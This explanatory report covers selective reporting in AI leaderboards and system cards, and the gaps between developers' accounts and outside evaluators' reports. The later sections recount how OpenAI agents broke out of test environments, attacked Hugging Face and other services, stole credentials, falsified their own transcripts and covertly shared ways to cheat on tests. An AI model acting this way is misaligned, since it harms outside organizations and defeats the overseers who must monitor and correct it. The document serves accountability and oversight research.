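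If K equally good versions take the same test, the best score exceeds their true average by E[max(Z₁, …, Z_K)] × σ, on average. The first factor is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution, and σ is the standard error, which measures how much luck moves each score. For 27 versions, the first factor is almost exactly 2, so the best-scoring version appears about two standard errors better than it is, even if nobody has altered a score.

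This matters for Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, an influential public leaderboard for AI models. Visitors type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores like chess ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find models that companies were testing privately, they also collected about 5,800 contests from the site in early 2025 and recorded what the models answered about their own identity. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release and ten from Google. Another 16 Meta versions were on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. They found no private models from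 academic labs.

Companies did not have to publish the scores of these private versions. A reader who doesn't know how many scores went unpublished can't tell how much of the published score is due to luck, even if the unpublished scores aren't important in themselves.

Singh and colleagues also found that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data from the site, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) together received about 30%. In their experiment, raising the share of such data in the training mix from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%.

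Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard. The study began after they noticed that one of Cohere's models was appearing less often than rival models.

### How much the private tests were worth

Singh and colleagues simulated the advantage of testing many versions, but their paper gives two incompatible results. In a summary, testing ten versions adds about 100 points to the best score, while in the main text, testing 20 versions adds about 50. Testing more versions can't produce a smaller gain in the same simulation.

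*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a test in which researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to Arena without disclosing that they were the same. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. It puts the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says that this gain shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. It also notes, correctly, that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error. This doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that can pick the higher of two scores benefits from this kind of error.

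Most of the disagreement over the size of the gain comes from different assumptions about how much the versions' scores vary. The table applies the formula to three cases. The first two assume evenly matched opponents and include only random variation in the votes. The third uses the spread in scores that would produce a 50-point gain from 20 versions.

| Versions tested | Luck only, 1,000 votes each (σ ≈ 11) | Luck only, 3,000 votes each (σ ≈ 6) | Spread implied by the simulation (σ ≈ 27) |
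|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points | 15 points |
| 10 | 17 | 10 | 42 |
| 20 | 21 | 12 | 50 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 | 54 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 | 61 |

The operators' figure of 11 points is close to the 14 in the second column. A spread of 27 points is far too wide to come from luck alone after 3,000 votes, so most of it would have to reflect real differences between the versions. The company would then have found a model that voters really prefer, as the operators argue, but it would still have an advantage over a rival that submitted only one version. A model chosen to please Arena's voters also may not be better at anything else.

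*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) estimated that picking the best of 27 adds 32 to 56 points, depending on the evaluation setup. Those figures come from only 4,676 contests and would be lower with more votes. On this evidence, luck probably adds 10 or 15 points to a score based on several thousand votes. That can be enough to pass several models in a crowded part of the leaderboard, but it is far less than 100 points.

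The two sides also disagreed about whether Arena had favored large companies. Singh and colleagues described an unstated policy that benefited a few providers. Arena's operators answered that they had published their rules on testing unreleased models in March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many versions as the site had room for. They also promised to state explicitly that providers could test several versions, which suggests that the published rules had not made this clear.

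### What happened afterward

In their first public reply, the operators said, "We only publish the score for the model they release publicly." The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed because he thought this missed the paper's point. If a company releases whichever version scored best, the published score is still the highest of many.

Meta had not met even that standard. Its Llama 4 entry on the leaderboard was a version customized to appeal to voters, and the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), Meta's former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. His account confirms selective reporting, but it does not confirm that Meta inflated a score by picking the luckiest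 of the 27 private versions.

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. The table compares them with the current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Recommendation | Current policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Arena shares private results only with the provider, which may withdraw an unreleased model |
| Cap the number of private versions, for example at three at once | No fixed cap |
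| Retire proprietary and open models at equal rates | No such rule |
| Stop showing large companies' models more often | Public models typically have equal chances of appearing, with some adjustments |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

Under LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), models with higher scores still appeared more often from September of that year. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that since September 18, 2025, a model tested anonymously before release has carried a "preliminary" tag as a warning until it has collected enough new votes.

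New votes only gradually reduce the effect of luck in the old ones. In their reply, the operators proposed lifting the label after 2,000 new votes. If a model already had 3,000 votes from private testing and Arena kept counting them, 60% of the original inflation would remain at that point. The operators' current policy specifies only "enough fresh votes".

By April 2026, Arena had also added a rule to prevent the kind of confusion Llama 4 caused. A company that wants a score published before its model's official release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical (Arena, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, 2026). But companies can still test many versions privately, and readers don't learn how many.

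### Few studies of AI results, and fewer of safety

Researchers have rarely applied medicine's tests for selective reporting to AI evaluations, and apparently never to the safety results in system cards. A few studies have used related methods on other results.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) presents a method that could help detect selective reporting. It uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to estimate each model's general ability and each benchmark's difficulty, then uses these estimates to predict any model's score on any benchmark. If developers publish mainly flattering results, models should tend to beat their predicted scores on the benchmarks that developers care about most. The predictions were fairly accurate for benchmarks with many scores, with some exceptions.

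Such exceptions are hard to interpret, since a model may beat its prediction simply because its developer trained it for that kind of task. Anthropic's models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images, which Ho and colleagues took as weak evidence of specialization. The data also cover only about a fifth of possible model-benchmark pairs, so modest selective reporting could easily go unnoticed.

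*The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026) looked for selective reporting of computing costs in a sample of 1,122 cases where AI replaced an older scientific method. Authors were about equally likely to report costs whether or not the AI had performed better (p = 0.814). This test could not rule out the more obvious problem, that authors leave out costs because the costs are high.

*Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026), a review of methods for making AI systems more efficient, could not use funnel plots because it had no effect sizes to plot, only a count of how many papers reported an improvement. Instead, it checked how many papers reported only quality or only efficiency, and whether papers in named journals or conferences reported improvements more often than preprints did.

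The largest collection of AI test results contains little information about how the tests were run. *Evaluation Cards* draws on Every Eval Ever, a community repository, and covers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test is missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. In the 180 pairs of model and benchmark with results from both the developer and an outsider, the outsiders reported 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers reported none.

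Researchers could use the repository for a simple test of selective reporting. If developers selectively publish flattering results, their scores should usually be higher than those outsiders get for the same model on the same benchmark. However, 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs have results from only one party. Where several organizations reported comparable results, the scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 groups. Different settings or chance could explain many of these gaps, so a researcher would have to check whether the developers' scores were consistently higher.

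### Why system cards rarely allow these tests

Most system cards contain too few numbers for statistical tests of selective reporting. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, lists nine capability tests. If each of nine independent tests had an 80% chance of a favorable result, all nine would be favorable about 13% of the time, so even a perfect record would not prove selective reporting. The tests also measure different things, so they can't be used in a funnel plot, which needs many measurements of the same thing. Many companies publish even less. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), only four of 13 companies tested their models for risks before release and reported the results at release. Only one of them, IBM, published a risk evaluation that outsiders could reproduce.

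Pooling system cards from many companies would make bunching only slightly easier to detect. Out of 30 independent scores close to a danger threshold, at least 20 would have to fall on the safe side for the imbalance to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Collecting that many close results would take years, and developers often change their tests and thresholds in the meantime.

Developers often leave out margins of error too, but readers can sometimes estimate them from the number of questions. Astra's score of 55.78% on 322 virology questions has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points, if each question is treated as an independent sample. Many published scores, however, come from a mixture of tasks, repeated attempts and automated judges, and readers can't work out the error without more detail.

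Results within a card are also likely to be correlated, because they come from the same model. A model that refuses too few dangerous requests in one test will probably do so in another, and a faulty automated judge can distort several scores at once. Treating such results as independent can make an ordinary run of good scores look like evidence of concealment.

Companies usually don't report in the model card how many times they ran each test or on how many versions of the model. Without those counts, a reader can't correct a score for selection, even if they know the margin of error.

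### Data that would make the tests usable

The most useful additions would be:

- the number of model versions and complete runs for each test, with every score
- results for each question, with dangerous content removed, so that outsiders could calculate margins of error and see which tests rise and fall together
- the danger thresholds, published before testing
- some tests that stay the same across models and companies

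*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) also recommends that developers publicly register in advance what evidence would point to a substantial increase in risk. So far, none of the benchmarks in *Evaluation Cards* has a link to a registered plan.

Leaderboards can seek more disclosure without industry-wide agreement. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) proposes that they ask for a standard file describing how each test was run and show beside each score which details the developer gave. Readers would still have to rely on developers to count their own attempts honestly. Arena runs the private tests for its own leaderboard, so it could avoid that problem by publishing the number of versions each company tried beside the score of the one it released.

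## Where outside evaluators' reports and developers' claims differ

Outside evaluators can run their own tests or read a developer's internal records, and their reports give the public a second account of the same model or incident. If an evaluator found something that is missing from the developer's account, the developer may have withheld it. But two honest accounts can also differ because their writers looked at different things. Before accusing anyone, a reader should compare:

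- the version of the model
- the safeguards that were switched on
- the time each side had
- the data each side saw
- who could edit the text
- which findings appear in only one of the two accounts

### Two scores for o3

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI, the research organization that built FrontierMath, tested it and found that it solved about 10%. Some observers questioned OpenAI's honesty.

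Most of the gap probably came from differences in the models and the tests. OpenAI had tested an early version of o3 with a great deal of computing power, but released a different model tuned for use in products. The sets of problems also differed, with 180 in OpenAI's test and 290 in Epoch's. OpenAI had also published a lower score in December, close to the one Epoch later got.

The change of problems can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 correct answers. Even if Epoch's set included all 180 and the same model had failed all of the other 110, it would have scored about 15.5%. The model or its settings must therefore account for some of the difference. OpenAI had not hidden the lower score, but anyone who remembered only the headline score would have expected too much of the model customers could use.

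### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

Accounts of an incident are harder to compare than test scores, because outsiders can't rerun the incident. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the agents behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

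The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000, to analyze the data. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other.

OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which covered June 26 to July 13. Nearly all the evidence dated from July 7 or later, and the investigators saw only one transcript from before July 6. They agreed to answer seven questions, including one OpenAI had added about whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behavior. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes.

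The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI also limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning. Their private report to OpenAI had contained more than 100, so they paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI commented on several drafts, and the investigators changed some of the emphasis and tone in response. They did not see OpenAI's own report before both came out on August 26.

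METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents on July 28, the day before the two sides agreed on these terms. The table compares the access METR wanted, as summarized in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, with the access the investigators got.

| What METR wanted for a full investigation | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
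| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behavior | None, because the origins of the behavior were out of scope |
| Weeks or months | Six days on site |

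OpenAI explained the first restriction by saying that it had deactivated the unreleased model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. METR had also acknowledged that a narrower investigation could give the public basic facts sooner. But without the model, the investigators couldn't test whether it would behave the same way in a slightly different situation.

### Checking whether the data was complete

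The investigators began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and soon received about 200 more. In their first draft, they wrote that they couldn't draw confident conclusions because they didn't know how complete the data was.

On their second visit, the investigators estimated how much of the relevant activity their transcripts covered. They took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and identified 15 that concerned the attack. They then searched the transcripts for the agents that had written those 15 messages and found only three. A sample that small is consistent with a share anywhere from about 4% to 48%. OpenAI repeated the check with around 300 messages and put the share at roughly 30%, which meant the investigators had been studying a minority of the relevant activity.

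The investigators wrote this limitation into their next draft. OpenAI then invited them back and gave them a much larger set, selected by a simple search for any agent that had used the message board. This time they could trace 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in the set, though six of those matches were less certain.

The larger set changed the findings. The investigators learned only on the third visit that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts, and they eventually found this in about 7% of the transcripts. If they had published after the second visit, their report would have missed the falsification, and readers would have seen no redaction to alert them, because OpenAI would not have removed anything.

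OpenAI was still investigating and had said that collecting everything the investigators wanted would take substantially longer, so the early gap doesn't show that it was hiding the other transcripts. It also confirmed an unflattering estimate of its own data and then fixed the problem. An evaluator that describes only the evidence it received can't show how much is missing, so readers of any outside report should look for an estimate like this one.

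### What appears in only one of the two reports

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, compared OpenAI's report on the attack with an outside report. OpenAI's 37 pages covered events from before the attack to the days after it, while the outside report's 91 pages covered a much shorter period.

| | OpenAI's report | METR and Redwood's report |
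|---|---|---|
| Main subject | The whole incident and OpenAI's response | The agents' behavior, reasoning and cooperation |
| OpenAI's monitoring | Missed the attack, and some early signals could have prompted a faster response | Out of scope |
| The agents' messages | One hypothetical example | Many real examples |
| Instructions given to the agents | Exact prompt omitted | Described in outline |

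OpenAI's admission about its monitoring is credible, since a company has little reason to invent its own failure. But the investigators had no mandate to check it, so readers can't tell from their report whether the failure was worse than OpenAI described. Outside reports also aren't always more critical than the developer's. Someone who read only METR and Redwood's report would have learned little about OpenAI's mistakes.

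The outside investigators, METR and Redwood, also corrected a common account of the attack. The Decoder had described the agents' goal as stealing the answers to a test, but the investigators found that the agents could already produce answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. The attack is no less serious, but anyone trying to prevent another one would need to know the agents' goal.

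Forlini asked OpenAI why it had left out the exact prompt and got no reply. The omission probably doesn't matter much, because the investigators reported the substance of the instructions, including a warning that agents would fail if they solved a task in an unapproved way. OpenAI's report also left out the agents' more disturbing messages. This may have softened the report, but OpenAI employees had shown some of those messages at the Black Hat security conference three weeks earlier.

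In a footnote to the outside report, Wijk and colleagues list some of the terms OpenAI searched for when it selected the first transcripts, but leave out others because those terms name outside services that nobody had publicly connected with the incident. A reader can infer that OpenAI thought those services might appear in the transcripts of an attack, but not that the agents broke into them. The services may be among the four other platforms where, according to The Decoder, OpenAI had already said that credentials were compromised.

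Agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. OpenAI says in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the outside assessment "informed its own analysis", and the outside investigators worked from data OpenAI supplied. If that data contained an error, both reports could repeat it.

Wijk and colleagues mark many of the claims they took on trust with phrases such as "OpenAI stated" or "OpenAI attested", which helps readers separate them from the claims the investigators checked. One claim marked this way is that the transcripts were unredacted, although the investigators also saw no sign of redaction. Another is that they were missing no critical steps between June 26 and July 6. The claims they checked include their reconstruction of when each event happened, which they tested against exact times from OpenAI's records.

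### What a redaction statement lets a reader infer

Wijk and colleagues state at the top of their report that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions." The exception and the word "additional" show that OpenAI did redact some important information and that the report marks where. One marked redaction covers how OpenAI had trained and used the unreleased model, which someone looking for the cause of the behavior would want to know.

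The statement could also be true if the report had unmarked redactions that the investigators thought unimportant. It covers only "our conclusions", meaning the answers to the seven questions. OpenAI could have removed an embarrassing fact about its safeguards without making the statement false, because the safeguards were out of scope. The statement also doesn't cover evidence that OpenAI never showed the investigators, or a sentence that they softened after hearing OpenAI's comments.

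The investigators' statement is still quite informative, because they could have changed it to warn readers if OpenAI had removed something important and refused to let them say so. OpenAI therefore had a reason to agree on wording for each important redaction. This addresses the problem in the models of silence described earlier, in which a company can hide bad news because nobody outside knows whether the news exists.

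In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR warned that it should not be considered to have audited GPT-4 or Claude. It had carried out its early pilots with those models under nondisclosure agreements, with no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it had found, so its silence about the models was not evidence that they were safe.

Lucas Sato of METR listed what it had redacted from its GPT-5 report: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said none of this had affected the conclusions. A list like his is better than a general assurance because readers can judge whether the missing items sound important.

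A report can also be impossible for readers to check even when nothing in it is redacted. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's risk report had no specific redactions that the company wanted METR to comment on. But the report relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring. METR tried to mark where such evidence had influenced its own conclusions, so readers know which of those conclusions they have to take on trust.

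The terms on what evaluators may disclose can also become more restrictive. From July 21 to August 11, 2026, METR and Redwood tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted.

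This work overlapped with the Hugging Face investigation and involved the same company and two nonprofits, but readers got a redaction statement in only one case. Some secrecy was justified because a full account of the flaws might have helped an attacker. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws in its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. The evaluators said they expected more transparency in future.

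### The Frontier Risk Report

Redactions become more complicated when several companies take part. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might deliberately cause harm. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and supplied non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally.

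METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose in the public version, but had "no editorial control", according to METR's announcement, reposted in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR also included a redaction statement about whether information important to its conclusions was missing.

The distinction between withholding evidence and editing a report is useful but has limits. A company that can't change METR's conclusions may still be able to make an unfavorable one less persuasive by withholding the evidence for it. METR then has to state the conclusion with less support or leave it out.

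Even under these terms, METR published findings that were unfavorable to the developers. It described 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, sometimes faking results or trying to hide what they had done. METR's main conclusion, summarized in its *Progress Report* (2026), was that agents inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge.

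Because four large developers agreed to METR's assessment, readers can also ask why others didn't take part, although METR may not have invited them. If METR had assessed only one company, its competitors could have stayed silent without anyone noticing.

### Why the investigators accepted the terms

Wijk and colleagues argue that the Hugging Face investigation was valuable because outsiders arrived while OpenAI was still working out what had happened. They describe OpenAI's researchers as forthcoming and call the exercise "an excellent precedent" for investigating such incidents. OpenAI allowed three visits instead of the one it had first promised, and provided much more data than promised.

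The outside evaluators also say in a footnote that they knew their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They write that "these considerations impacted judgment calls we made" while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but they stand by their substantive claims.

Taking no fee removes only some of this pressure, because an evaluator still needs the developer to give it access and may not be invited back after publishing a harsh report. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, so it doesn't need OpenAI's money, but it can't investigate an incident inside OpenAI unless OpenAI lets it in.

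A second problem probably biased the findings in the same direction. The investigators had too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models whose agents had carried out the attack. They found that its analysis often took the agents' point of view and once failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called the analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express article *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

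The wish to keep OpenAI cooperative and the credulous analysis would both tend to make the report milder, so its unfavorable findings are easier to trust than its reassuring ones. Wijk and colleagues had no obvious incentive to exaggerate when they wrote that about 700 agents joined the attack. Their finding of few attempts to deceive humans is harder to trust, given which model did most of the searching, and they say they can't rule out stronger examples.

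Critics think the terms were unacceptable even if the investigators were honest. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI had dictated the terms and limited the work to the week of the attack. That period fits the evidence the investigators saw better than the official dates do. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs a research nonprofit, complained that companies can operate thousands of agents with "no oversight, no requirements, no licensing." OpenAI replied that it had invited the researchers into its offices.

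Heidy Khlaaf, another former OpenAI employee, objected to the idea that trade secrets justify such limits. She argued in AI Now Institute's *After OpenAI’s Bots Went Rogue, Watchdogs Were Kept on a Short Leash* that safety specialists get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though the makers of those systems also care about intellectual property. Her comparison is a good answer to the claim that intellectual property makes access impossible. It doesn't settle how much the specialists should publish, since an inspector can see everything and keep some of it confidential.

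The critics are right about the scope, which limited what the public learned more than the redactions did. Readers can see where a marked redaction removed information, but the investigators never examined most of what OpenAI had ruled out of scope. But the investigators published the terms, and without them critics would have had a harder time making much of their case.

### Outside results inside a developer's own report

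Readers often learn of an evaluator's findings from the developer's system card, where the developer decides how to present them. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, for example, includes results from the UK AI Security Institute consistent with OpenAI's finding that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. But the institute had not finished testing the monitors, so the card lacks an outside check on an important point.

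Astra never attacked the off-limits system in the simulated hacking test. This is OpenAI's most reassuring result about Astra's conduct, and it came from OpenAI alone. Zero attacks in one simulation don't show that Astra would behave as well in another. A reader can therefore look for tests of the same tendency in the institute's publications and check whether they used the same version of Astra with the same safeguards. If the results differ, the six comparisons at the start of this section apply.

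An evaluator's list of publications can also reveal gaps. METR has published summaries of its pre-release evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, but by November 5, 2026, it had listed none for Astra. OpenAI had said in August that some AI safety organizations would test Astra, but it did not promise that METR would be one of them. METR may never have tested Astra, so the gap is only a reason to ask METR whether it did.

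### Proposals for more independent access

In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic committed to admitting "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a company. Anthropic says these evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's and could observe training and talk to staff, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. This arrangement could remove the worst limits of the Hugging Face investigation, in which three people had six days and could not study how the behavior arose during training.

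Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. The two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture has more to lose from offending Anthropic than a nonprofit that takes no money from it, though both depend on Anthropic for access. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money, and it acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for access, funding or reporting.

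The test of OpenAI's monitoring system shows why reporting standards matter. OpenAI gave the evaluators access to internal code and documents, but the public learned less about the redactions than it had about those in the Hugging Face report. Deeper access can lead to stricter secrecy because evaluators see more information that competitors or hackers would want. The Straits Times reports that companies fear evaluators will take proprietary information to rivals. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

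Staufer, Yang and colleagues made a less demanding proposal in *Audit Cards* (2025). They want every evaluation to come with a standard description of the evaluators, what they examined, their methods and access, how they protected the integrity of the process, and how others could review the work. Most existing evaluation reports they reviewed left out important context, such as conflicts of interest and the type of access.

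Wijk and colleagues published much of what an audit card would require, including their access, their scope, OpenAI's power to redact and their own doubts. If every evaluation had a card, readers could see at once that the Hugging Face investigators had a redaction statement and that the team testing OpenAI's monitoring didn't. But a card only describes the terms of an evaluation, so an evaluator could fill one in perfectly even if the company had refused to show it anything important.

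A government can change the terms by making outside examination compulsory. The accord that leading AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 includes a commitment to external auditors, but it is voluntary. Illinois will require audits from 2028. A developer that disliked one audit couldn't cancel the next if it was legally required, so auditors would have less reason to soften their findings to get invited back. They could still have a financial reason to do so if the developer chooses and pays them. And if a developer can narrow the scope, as OpenAI did, an honest auditor might never see the result that outsiders most need to know about.

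## Incidents first revealed by victims, outside researchers and journalists

A developer that gets a bad result in its own laboratory usually holds the only record of it. If one of its AI agents breaks into another organization's computers, that organization has a record too, such as server logs, altered files or the edit history of a web page. The developer can't delete that record or decide when someone publishes it.

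Outsiders can reveal an incident only if somebody notices the intrusion, connects it to an AI developer and is willing to talk. All three conditions were met fairly quickly after the attack on Hugging Face, but in other cases in 2026 the victims noticed nothing, or mistook the agents for ordinary spammers.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew yet whose agent it was. The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's technical report of August 26.

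| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An OpenAI team sees signs of agents leaving messages for each other and using the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A security alert leads OpenAI staff to a hacking test in progress, which they allow to continue |
| July 5 | OpenAI shuts down an internal system that agents had taken over |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| July 8–13 | Agents get out of the test environment and attack Hugging Face |
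| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer of Hugging Face, asks whether its own data is affected |
| July 19 | An OpenAI monitoring tool raises an alert |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident the day after it made the connection, which is fast, but it made the connection partly by talking to the victim, Hugging Face. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that it had already done so.

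In its July 21 statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally." That was accurate, but the alert came three days after Hugging Face's announcement, and OpenAI didn't give the date of the alert. The statement also omitted the events in the first three rows of the table, which OpenAI disclosed in August. Hugging Face couldn't have revealed those events because they happened on OpenAI's systems.

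OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages in early July. Some of its staff therefore knew of warning signs weeks before the attack, but the company as a whole may not have understood them until its investigation. An outsider can't tell from the published dates how much of this OpenAI could have included in what it published on July 21.

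On July 28, OpenAI disclosed that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the attack, and a few more in other tests. Hugging Face published its own technical report the next day. It included code and evidence from Hugging Face's systems, which Forlini noted were missing from OpenAI's later report. A victim's records can also support the developer's version of events. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face's report backed OpenAI's claim that the agents had been trying to solve their test and had no malicious intent.

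In July, OpenAI had described the other affected accounts as "a small number of cases". By October 1, it had notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents, according to CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. The July statement may still have been honest, because it covered only what OpenAI had found by then, and the later notices also went to owners of websites that agents had only edited or disrupted.

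### The Australian Medicare portal

In June, an OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It retrieved some non-public data, though OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. In November, the government released almost 100 pages of correspondence about the incident, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* used to reconstruct what happened.

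| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 18 (June 19 in Australia) | The agent enters the portal |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| September 11 | The agency's security staff read the email |
| September 15 | They confirm the weakness and take the portal offline |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of the incident |
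| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public |
| October 6 | OpenAI apologizes at a parliamentary hearing |

The public learned of the breach 98 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 55 days to find it, then knew about it for at least 29 more before emailing the agency. During the last 14 days, the agency and then the government looked into the breach without announcing it.

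OpenAI is clearly responsible for the 29-day delay. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told the hearing that the company wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he also said that staff had treated the incident as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts. The company emailed the agency's inbox for public reports of security flaws, where nobody read the message for almost 36 hours.

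It is less clear who was responsible for the silence in the last 14 days. On September 18, government staff worried that OpenAI might publicize the breach before they were ready, and the agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. The documents described by Information Age don't show whether OpenAI agreed, but they do show that a victim can want secrecy too, so it would have been unfair for an outsider to blame OpenAI alone.

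Services Australia had the logs but didn't know they contained evidence of a breach. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. After the email, the agency could use the logs to check whether the agent had done more than OpenAI admitted.

The attack on Hugging Face led OpenAI to review old training and test runs, and it found the breach during that review (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026)). Hugging Face's alertness therefore helped to expose an incident that another victim had missed. Kwon said that OpenAI now notifies affected organizations before it knows all the details, and that it had recently told the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours.

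### Posts on a German wiki

DseWiki is a largely dormant German-language site about programming that anyone can edit. According to Willison's summary of the researchers' timeline, agents began posting there on May 24, and a moderator cleaned up their posts as spam on June 2. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from June 16, stopped on June 22 and returned briefly on July 1 and 2.

The moderator had noticed the activity but apparently did not know what was behind it. Wikis keep a history of changes, and in early September the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, published an analysis of more than 15,000 edits. They concluded that the agents belonged to OpenAI and had used the wiki to share answers and ways of cheating on tests. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it.

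*OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) and TechSpot describe several kinds of evidence that the researchers offered. The other explanations in the table are ones a skeptic could have raised at the time.

| Evidence | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|
| About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI | Anyone can choose such a name on an open wiki |
| Traffic came from Microsoft's Azure cloud and from ChatGPT's tool for opening web pages | Both have many users outside OpenAI |
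| Visits came from internet addresses owned by OpenAI | The visitors might have been agents, with no employee watching |
| The edits stopped abruptly after visits linked to OpenAI | The test might simply have ended |

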